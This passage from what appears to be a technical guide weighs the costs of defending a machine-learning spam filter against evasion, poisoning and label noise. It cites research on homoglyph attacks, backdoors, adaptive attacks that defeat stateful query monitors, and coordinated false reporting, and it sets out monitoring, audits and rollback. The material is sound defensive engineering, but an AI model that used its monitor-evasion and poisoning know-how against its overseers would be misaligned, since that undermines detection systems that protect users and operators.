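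cₐp(s₀ − s₁) − cₙ(1 − p)z.

If the robust filter missed 10% of reworked spam, it would stop 3,300 more of the 10,000 attacks but make 4,950 more ordinary errors. At $1 for each successful attack or ordinary error, the operators would lose $1,650 a month even if the filter cost nothing to build. It would save money only if a successful attack cost more than 1.5 times as much as an ordinary error.

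A measure that discourages attacks could do better. Raff and colleagues suggest barriers such as requiring a credit card to sign up, which they acknowledge inconvenience legitimate users. If a barrier halved the number of attacks on the normal filter, about 2,150 fewer would get through, with no loss of accuracy.

Experiments on real messages also show that the assumption can be too pessimistic. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) altered up to 10% of the characters in phishing emails, and their best detector's accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 96.0%. This was a single standard attack, so a determined phisher might do better. After adversarial training, the detector was 98.6% accurate on the altered test data, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy on unaltered mail, so a team cannot tell how much the training lowered it.

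*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports both the harm from attacks and the drawback of defending against them. One attack replaced letters in spam with lookalikes from other alphabets, which cut a detector's catch rate from 99.0% to 41.3%. Adversarial training raised the rate for altered spam to 99.5% but lowered it for unaltered spam to 97.9%. If that 1.1-point loss applied to all ordinary messages and every error were equally harmful, the training would reduce total harm once more than about 1.9% of messages used this attack. But the test set had only 300 spam messages, so the loss amounts to about three messages and could be due to chance.

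The benefit also depended on knowing the attack in advance. When the researchers trained the detector on two other kinds of alteration, it caught only 79.7% of the messages with lookalike letters.

### When more protection stops paying

Each additional layer of protection needs its own comparison of expected loss and cost. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested an attack that rearranges malicious programs without changing what they do. It succeeded 13% of the time against an undefended detector. Training the detector on altered versions of recent malware reduced this to 5.1% and had little effect on its detection of ordinary malware.

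Adding altered versions of older malware reduced the attack's success rate further, to 3.2%. But it lowered malware detection by between 32% and 44% and made training 76.8 times as expensive. If the smaller drop is 32 percentage points and all missed malware does equal harm, adding these samples would reduce expected losses only if roughly 94% of malware used this attack, even before counting the extra training costs.

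*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) compares two defences in dollars. The cheaper one costs $401,000 a year less than adversarial training, but 34.4% of attacks succeed against it, compared with 28.6%. The paper concludes that the savings more than make up for the higher success rate. Whether they do depends on how many attacks there are and how much each successful one costs. At $100 per successful attack, the savings would cover the extra losses up to about 69,000 attempts a year.

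Accuracy also may not show which kinds of errors a protection adds. In spam filtering, blocking a legitimate message usually costs more than letting spam through, so operators should price the two errors separately. If each blocked legitimate message cost $5 and all 4,950 extra errors in the example were blocked legitimate messages, they would cost $24,750. *FraudBench* (2026) recommends judging fraud models by measures sensitive to rare cases, because when fraud is rare, a model can approve every payment and still be highly accurate.

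### Which attacks justify a robust model

Raff and colleagues also rate combinations of attack and access for an average company. Their table includes grey-box attackers, who know some details of the model, and attacks that steal the model or its private training data:

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic; p low | Realistic; p medium | Impractical; p near zero |
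| Poisoning | Unrealistic; p near zero | Unrealistic; p near zero | Impractical; p near zero |
| Theft of model or data | Solvable; p low | Solvable; p low | Impractical; p near zero |

"Solvable" means that other techniques, such as adding random noise to protect private data, can greatly reduce the risk. The paper rates white-box attacks as impractical because someone with full access to a company's model and data probably has easier ways to harm the company. A robust model is therefore most likely to be useful against evasion by outsiders with limited access.

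The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement rather than measured frequencies, and they make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. The email filter resembles these exceptions because its attackers are persistent and profit from success.

### Whether poisoning really has a probability near zero

Raff and colleagues give several reasons for their rating of poisoning: earlier experiments often found it ineffective, companies can check who labels their data or return to an older version, and an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could put the effort to better use elsewhere. The later finding that 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor in a language model weakens the last reason, because it shows that some poisoning takes little effort. It does not show how often anyone tries it.

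IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) provides some evidence on how often these attacks occur. Of the 600 organisations in the study, all of which had suffered a data breach, 13% reported one that involved their AI models or applications. Of these, 21% reported evasion and 15% reported poisoning, and they could select more than one type. That works out at about 2.7% and 2.0% of all the organisations, or roughly 16 and 12 of them.

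These figures do not support rating evasion as realistic and poisoning as practically impossible. But they are small and rely on respondents' own classification.

The costs are also hard to transfer. Breaches involving an attack on an AI model cost $4.46 million on average in the 2025 study. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists poisoning among the costliest types but gives no figure. These averages cover whole data breaches, including legal costs and lost business, while blocking one shop's receipts would cost far less.

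A project's data source is a better guide to its poisoning risk than a single rating for all companies. If trusted staff collect and label everything, a near-zero probability of poisoning by outsiders may be reasonable. Raff and colleagues recommend cryptographically signing each item and its label, which would reveal any later change. The remaining risk comes mainly from the labellers.

Like checksums, signatures give little protection to a project that trains on public web pages. Poisoning is clearly feasible for such a project, but its frequency is unknown, so the team should calculate the expected loss for a range of probabilities. The same applies to the email filter.

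The operators can calculate the probability at which a protection would break even, instead of choosing a single estimate. Suppose a campaign would block about 1,000 of the shop's receipts before the operators noticed, at a total cost of $20,000. An alert for coordinated reports costs $800 a year and would prevent 80% of the damage, or $16,000. The alert pays for itself if the chance of a campaign is above 800/16,000, or 5% a year. The operators' estimate runs from 0.5% to 10%, so they can't be sure it would, but they can now discuss whether the chance is above 5% rather than whether poisoning is "likely".

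### What it costs to correct labels

For label noise, the probability of failure is close to one. The operators need to know how much it costs to correct labels and how much the corrections improve the filter.

About 12,000 of the 200,000 weekly labels are wrong. Suppose the operators use a broad search that flags 16,000 messages, and reviewers check them for $0.10 each. The review costs $1,600 and corrects 9,600 labels, or about 17 cents per correction. Reviewing messages at random would cost about $1.67 per correction, because only 6% of the labels are wrong. Finding the remaining 2,400 errors would mean checking the other 184,000 messages, at about $7.67 per correction.

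Correcting a label for seventeen cents is worthwhile only if it improves the filter. If each error costs $1, the weekly review has to prevent 1,600 errors a week to cover its cost. The filter makes about 231,000 predictions a week, so its accuracy would have to rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

The operators can test this by paying for one week's review, then training one copy of the filter on the original labels and another on the corrected ones. They can then compare the two copies on a carefully labelled test set. They should first try the cheaper fixes, which are fitting the labels less closely and no longer counting all unreported mail as legitimate, because relabelling may help much less once these are in place.

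### Rare and severe losses

Expected loss treats a steady small loss and a rare disaster as equal if their averages are the same. Suppose label noise costs a small company $10,000 every year, while a backdoor has a 2% chance each year of costing it $500,000. Both have an expected loss of $10,000 a year, but only the backdoor could bankrupt the company. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) notes that expected loss is a lower limit on the cost of security failures to a risk-averse firm.

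One way to account for the difference is to measure the average loss in the worst 5% of years, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR₉₅). For the label noise, this is still $10,000. For the backdoor, the worst 5% of years consist of the 2% with a $500,000 loss and another 3% with none, so the average is $200,000.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use this measure to price insurance for AI agents:

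premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR₉₅.

θ is the insurer's margin, and λ sets how much weight to give the worst cases. With θ = 0 and λ = 0.1, the premium would be $11,000 for the label noise and $30,000 for the backdoor. Their rule for human review resembles the break-even calculation, since the system calls for it only when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost.

The researchers tested the method on records of 1,000 real runs by coding agents, and the controls reduced CVaR₉₅ by 72%. No history of insurance claims for AI agents exists yet, so they calculated the dollar losses from documented assumptions about each customer's assets and the harm an action could do. Their risk score was only modestly good at identifying dangerous runs, at 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The model covers costly mistakes by agents, so it does not estimate how often evasion or poisoning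 occurs.

Other recent risk models lack loss records too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) relies on estimates from human experts and from language models acting as experts, and it concerns attackers who use AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adds that many companies depend on the same few AI models. If one of those models failed, all the companies using it could suffer losses at once, and an insurer could not rely on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the claims.

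### Harm to other people

A company that counts only its own costs can miss most of the damage from an attack. Suppose a successful phishing message costs the email provider $1 in customer support and the recipient $99, and an ordinary error costs $1. If the provider counts only its own costs, r is 1 and it should give up at most 0.95 points of accuracy for robustness. If it includes the recipient's loss, r is 100 and the limit rises to 47.7 points.

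The provider should also count outsiders' losses from ordinary errors, such as those of a customer who misses a receipt, which would lower r again. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for such losses in their contracts, leaving users to bear them. A protection can then be worth its cost to everyone combined but not to the company paying for it.

### Attackers who respond to the protection

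The break-even formula uses a fixed share of attacks, but attackers choose how often to attack. If spammers find that rewording works, they will probably do more of it. The robust filter that lost $1,650 a month when 1% of messages were attacks would save $5,050 a month if the share rose to 3%, before the cost of building it. The filter might also discourage spammers from trying, which would make it more valuable than the formula's estimate.

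Attackers may switch to a method the protection does not cover. Li and colleagues found that detectors trained to resist one of their two attacks gained no protection against the other. Secrecy may help for a while. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models the problem as a game between attacker and defender, using results from nine transfer attacks and 181 models, and finds that a provider can benefit from hiding that it has a defence.

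The operators should therefore repeat the calculation whenever an audit of the filter's predictions shows that the share of attacks has changed. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix their ordinary security weaknesses, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans even if it doesn't pay today.

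## Watching for the three failures after deployment

The operators' ratings and cost estimates describe the filter as it was when they tested it. Spammers, users and ordinary mail keep changing, and the operators retrain the filter every week, so they need to keep measuring and to decide in advance which results would change a rating.

### Random audits of predictions

In a random audit, experts check a random sample of the filter's predictions. Raff and colleagues recommend this for every project, even when the team isn't worried about attacks, because it gives an upper limit on how common attacks could be.

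Suppose the experts check 300 predictions and find no attacks. If attacks make up a share p of all predictions, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

The operators can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%. For a clean sample of n predictions, the limit is roughly 3/n.

An upper limit of 1% on the share of messages that are attacks is precise enough for some decisions. For example, the robust filter would lose $1,650 a month if 1% of messages were attacks, and would break even at about 1.5%. A clean audit is therefore good evidence against buying the filter, as long as a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary error.

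The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 2%. They can easily tell that a message is spam, but may not realise that the sender reworded it to get past the filter, or that an odd phrase in the footer is a backdoor trigger.

An audit of this size is also too small to reliably detect rare, targeted attacks. One per cent of the filter's predictions is 10,000 messages a month. If an attacker got 500 phishing messages through, they would be 0.05% of the total, and a sample of 300 would have a 14% chance of including at least one. The experts would have to check about 6,000 messages to raise that chance to 95%. They would have to check about 300,000 to have the same chance of finding one of ten messages aimed at a single company's accountants.

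Heavier sampling helps where an attack would do the most harm. Suppose 20,000 of the delivered messages link to newly registered websites, and all 500 phishing messages are among them. Attacks then make up 2.5% of that group, and a sample of 300 is almost certain to include at least one. But the result applies only to that group, so the operators still need the general sample.

Auditing email also means reading people's mail. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists privacy among the main obstacles to monitoring. Operators could restrict the audit to volunteers, though volunteers' mail may not be typical.

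### Detecting related queries

A spammer may test dozens of versions of a message before a campaign. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a way to detect this kind of testing for image classifiers. The monitor stores a compressed version of every image an account submits. It bans the account if a new image is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar images from that account.

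An attacker with many accounts can spread the queries among them, so the monitor in *Blacklight* (2020) compares each image with those from all accounts, using hashes of small pieces of the image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

That result did not hold once attackers adapted to the monitor. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), the attacker first probes the monitor to find out how much random change will keep a query from raising an alarm, then searches for an adversarial example using changes of that size. This raised success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%.

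*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) added a second test. The monitor first collects similar images. The comparison includes some secret randomness, so an attacker cannot easily work out what counts as similar. Once the monitor has at least 15 similar images, it checks whether the model's scores for them follow a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift towards a mistake. Successive pictures from a security camera are just as similar, but their scores show no such trend.

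The researchers mixed the first 50 queries of simulated attacks into thousands of ordinary pictures. These are the average results for five attacks on an ImageNet model:

| Monitor | Attack queries detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

The paper defines the false positive rate both as the share of harmless queries that are flagged and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. Under the first definition, a monitor with a 6% rate would raise about 60,000 false alarms a month on the email filter's harmless messages. Under the second, it would raise about six false alarms for every 100 correct ones.

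On average, the new monitor detected an attack within 45 queries on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the two attacks that the researchers timed needed at least 20,000 queries to produce an adversarial example, so there would be plenty of time to respond.

Lee and colleagues also tried the 2023 adaptive attack against the similarity test. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries, whereas it succeeded against Blacklight for 35% or 55% of ImageNet images, depending on the search method. But they used only 20 images from each dataset, and the attack was designed for older monitors. They also did not try to disguise the trend in the scores, for example by sending the queries out of order.

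The email filter has a problem similar to the camera's, because a newsletter may reach thousands of people in almost identical copies. Checking for falling spam scores could help distinguish a newsletter from a spammer's experiments. The operators can evaluate the monitor by repeating their evasion test and counting how many of the 100 permitted versions get through before it raises an alarm. The monitor will miss a spammer who succeeds within a few tries, waits until it has discarded the older records, or tests messages on a different filter.

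### Detecting unusual inputs

A monitor for unusual inputs records features such as a message's length, links and formatting, and raises an alarm when they differ too much from those of normal mail. It can detect attacks that nobody anticipated. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a case at Google in 2017, when a surge in the price of bitcoin led people to use the company's cloud computers for mining without paying. Google had not foreseen this, but an existing monitor detected the drastic change in how those machines used their resources.

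Altered inputs that look normal are much harder to catch, and adaptive attacks have defeated many detectors built to catch them. An attacker can also exploit a difference between what the filter reads and what the recipient sees. Bursztein reports that one spammer added a section full of reputable web addresses that recipients never saw, because Gmail displayed only the last of several duplicate sections. A check for hidden text would be more useful against this than a general measure of how unusual a message is.

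### Signed records and changes in the source of data

To find poisoned data after training, operators need to know where each example came from and whether anyone has changed it. Raff and colleagues recommend digital signatures, in which software uses a secret key to compute a code from each message and its label together. If either changes, the code no longer matches.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in four countries, also covers legitimate changes to the data. The person who makes a correction signs the new version, and a ledger that nobody can overwrite keeps the full history. The training software checks the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, the team should stop training and audit the whole database.

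Even with signed records, an attacker can alter a message before anyone labels it, or become a labeller. The 500 accounts that report a shop's receipts are labellers, so all their false reports would have valid signatures. But if the operators include the account and the time in each signed record, they can later find and remove everything those accounts submitted.

They can also look for changes in who supplies the labels. Bursztein writes that spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He advises limiting how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply. If the email filter's operators counted only one report per account per sender each week, the 500 accounts would contribute 500 false labels instead of 2,000. An alarm that goes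 off when many new accounts report the same sender would probably catch them, but not if the accounts were old and reported a variety of senders.

### Comparing each new model with its predecessor

Before replacing a filter with a retrained one, operators can run both on a protected test set. Experts label its messages, very few people can see or change them, and nobody trains on them. The set should include known attacks and examples of every important kind of legitimate mail. Bursztein recommends blocking the launch of any model that does badly on such a set. He also suggests a "dark launch", in which the new model processes real traffic without acting on it, so the team can see where its decisions differ from the old model's.

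This comparison misses backdoors unless a test message contains the trigger. It can also miss slow poisoning. If the alarm goes off at a fall of 0.5 percentage points, an attacker who lowers accuracy by 0.2 points a week will never set it off, though the filter will have lost two points after ten weeks. The operators should compare each new model with one from several months ago as well.

Rollback means returning to an earlier model, so operators have to keep old models with their training data and code. Raff and colleagues point out that if signatures protect the existing data, an attacker can tamper only with new data, so there is an earlier state to return to. Knowing how far back to go is difficult. If a phisher started planting messages with a trigger six weeks ago, last week's model already has the backdoor. The operators also have to remove the poisoned messages from storage, or they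 might train on them again. The older filter hasn't been trained on the latest spam, so a rollback has a drawback even when it works.

### Monitoring label quality

Many recipients judge the same mass mailing, so the operators get repeated labels for it without arranging extra labelling. They can track how often these labels agree, by class and by user, and investigate if agreement falls below its usual level.

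Raw agreement can be misleading when one class is much more common. If two people each label 90% of messages "legitimate" purely at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard measure called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 90% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A labeler who often disagrees with the others may be careless or malicious, or may label newsletters differently because they like receiving them.

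Regular expert checks on a sample of labels can also catch mistakes that most users share, unless the experts make them too, but these checks are expensive. If the operators check 1,000 labels a month, a rise in the error rate from 6% to 8% could easily be due to chance, while a rise to 9% probably would not be. Confident learning can direct reviewers to suspicious labels, but the sample used to track the error rate has to be random.

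### A fall in accuracy after retraining

Suppose that one week the old filter classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 messages in the protected test set correctly, and the new one 9,400. Accuracy has fallen from 95% to 94%. To see whether this could be chance, the operators count the messages on which only one of the two filters is right. The old filter alone is right on 180 and the new one alone on 80. The standard error of the difference is approximately

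√(180 + 80) / 10,000 ≈ 0.16 percentage points,

which gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The fall is too large to be an accident of which messages are in the test set. The operators keep the old filter in use and start looking for the cause:

1. They check that nobody has changed the code or settings, then retrain on the same data. Accuracy is again about 94%, so random variation in training is not to blame.
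2. Experts label 2,000 of this week's messages. The old filter gets 94.8% right and the new one 93.7%. The old filter still works well, so a change in the mail cannot explain much of the fall.
3. They break down the test results by type of message. Accuracy on the 1,000 newsletters has fallen from 90% to 80%, and accuracy on everything else is unchanged.
4. Experts check the labels of newsletters in the training data. Of the 20,000 that people wanted, an estimated 20% are labelled "spam", compared with 8% the week before. That is about 2,400 extra wrong labels.
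5. The operators look up who sent those reports.

If the reports came from about 2,000 long-standing accounts and concerned many publishers, they were probably mistakes, perhaps because an update to the email app moved the "report spam" button next to "delete". If they came from 500 recently opened accounts and all concerned one publisher, a coordinated attack is much more likely.

In both cases, the operators can remove the suspicious reports and retrain. If accuracy returns to 95%, the reports caused the fall, though this does not show why people sent them. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed a similar test for individual messages, which rejects any message that makes the filter noticeably worse when added to the training data. This test greatly reduced the harm from spam stuffed with ordinary words.

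The 2,400 extra errors raise the overall rate of wrong labels from 6% to only 7.2%, so the monthly expert sample would probably have missed them.

### Telling drift, attacks and mistakes apart

Drift is a change in the data a model receives, or in the right answer for a given input. Mail drifts when shops send more offers before Christmas, or when people lose patience with newsletters they used to welcome. *Risk Assessment in AI System Engineering* (Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), an Austrian study of practical projects, points out that researchers can examine attacks in isolation in a laboratory, but that in real systems attacks are commonly intertwined with drift. The study therefore considers performance and security together when assessing risk.

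According to the NSA guidance, slow changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb is a reasonable starting point but has many exceptions. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a switch from miles to kilometres in the incoming data, which would be abrupt. An attacker can also poison a model gradually.

The operators can learn more by combining several checks. These are the typical results:

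| Cause | Old filter on this week's mail | New filter compared with the old one | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in ordinary mail | Worse on new kinds of message | Often better on this week's mail | Mostly right |
| Evasion | Worse on spam | Similar, or better if users reported the new spam | Missed spam may be labelled "legitimate" |
| Poisoning | Unchanged | Worse on the attacker's targets | Wrong, from connected accounts |
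| Mistaken reports | Unchanged | Worse on messages that confuse people | Wrong, from many unconnected accounts |

Comparing the filter with one of a different design can also help identify evasion. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) explains that changes caused by attackers depend on the model in use, because attackers look for whatever it lets through. Spam written to evade this filter should therefore fool it more often than it fools the other one. There is no particular reason to expect the same of ordinary new spam.

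Sometimes the checks cannot distinguish between the causes. A competitor who buys old accounts and files one report from each leaves the same records as a crowd of annoyed customers. Poisoning that uses correct labels looks like a change in the mail. An attacker can also strike during real drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that well-crafted poison can then contradict the real changes in the data, or be mistaken for a new trend and use up the reviewers' limited time. If only a few messages are affected, there may be too little evidence to identify the cause.

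In such cases, operators should record the cause as unknown rather than choose the most convenient explanation. They can still roll back, limit reports per account and have experts label the affected messages, because these measures work whether or not anyone intended harm.

### When to change a rating

An alarm is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. Each entry in the register therefore needs an indicator, a threshold, an owner, an action and a review date. The operators might write:

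| Risk | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Action | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Attacks found in the monthly audit of 300 predictions | 2 | Filter engineers | Repeat the evasion test and the cost comparison | 1 March |
| Poisoning | New accounts reporting the same sender in a week | 50 | Account abuse team | Keep the reports out of training and check earlier weeks | 1 February |
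| Label noise | Wrong labels in the monthly expert sample | 9% | Data team | Find which messages are affected and correct the labelling rule | 1 March |

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the owner investigates and rates the risk again. If the alarm for new accounts catches a real poisoning campaign, the operators might raise the occurrence rating from 3 to 6, because they now know someone is trying to poison the data, and lower the detection rating from 9 to 3, because the alarm worked. The risk priority number would fall from 216 to 8 × 6 × 3 = 144, even though the threat is greater than they had thought. This is a good reason to keep the separate ratings as well as their product.

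Some events call for a new rating before any indicator moves:

- The team adds a data source, a group of labellers or a pretrained model from another supplier.
- It gives outsiders more access, for instance by publishing the model or showing its scores.
- It launches a new feature. Bursztein writes that attackers are very quick to probe these.
- An attack becomes more profitable, as free computing power did when the bitcoin price rose.
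- The organisation starts using the model where mistakes do more harm.
- Someone reports an attack on a similar system.

A team can follow MITRE ATLAS and the incident databases to learn about attacks elsewhere. Krawczyk and colleagues propose a shared collection of "indicators of compromise" for AI, which are traces left by known attacks. Security tools could check a team's own data and models for these traces. Their review also found gaps and quality problems in the existing sources.

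### Whether organisations monitor, and whether it helps

The best recent evidence on practice is the NIST report. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They found that developers and users of AI systems have begun to monitor them and agree that monitoring is needed, but lack trusted methods and standards.

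Many of the gaps are in the steps described above. Participants asked whether teams had measured normal performance before deployment, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review. They had trouble detecting drift and lacked reliable labels to check predictions against. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Participants also said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost.

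The report focuses on generative AI and collects anonymous remarks, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of organisations monitor their models. In the official survey, 24% of UK businesses that use or are considering AI had practices to manage its security risks. This is a rough upper limit on the share that monitor their models, since not all of those practices will include monitoring.

There is even less evidence on whether monitoring finds failures earlier. Rao and colleagues do not compare organisations that monitor with those that don't. Lee and colleagues measured early detection, but only of simulated attacks on image classifiers. Google's bitcoin case is a success, but companies are more likely to describe the attacks they caught than the ones they missed.

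The operators can collect their own evidence by running drills. A colleague could add 2,000 false reports to a copy of the training data without telling the people who watch the alarms, and record how many days they take to notice. If nobody notices before the model finishes retraining on that copy, the detection rating for poisoning should stay at 9.
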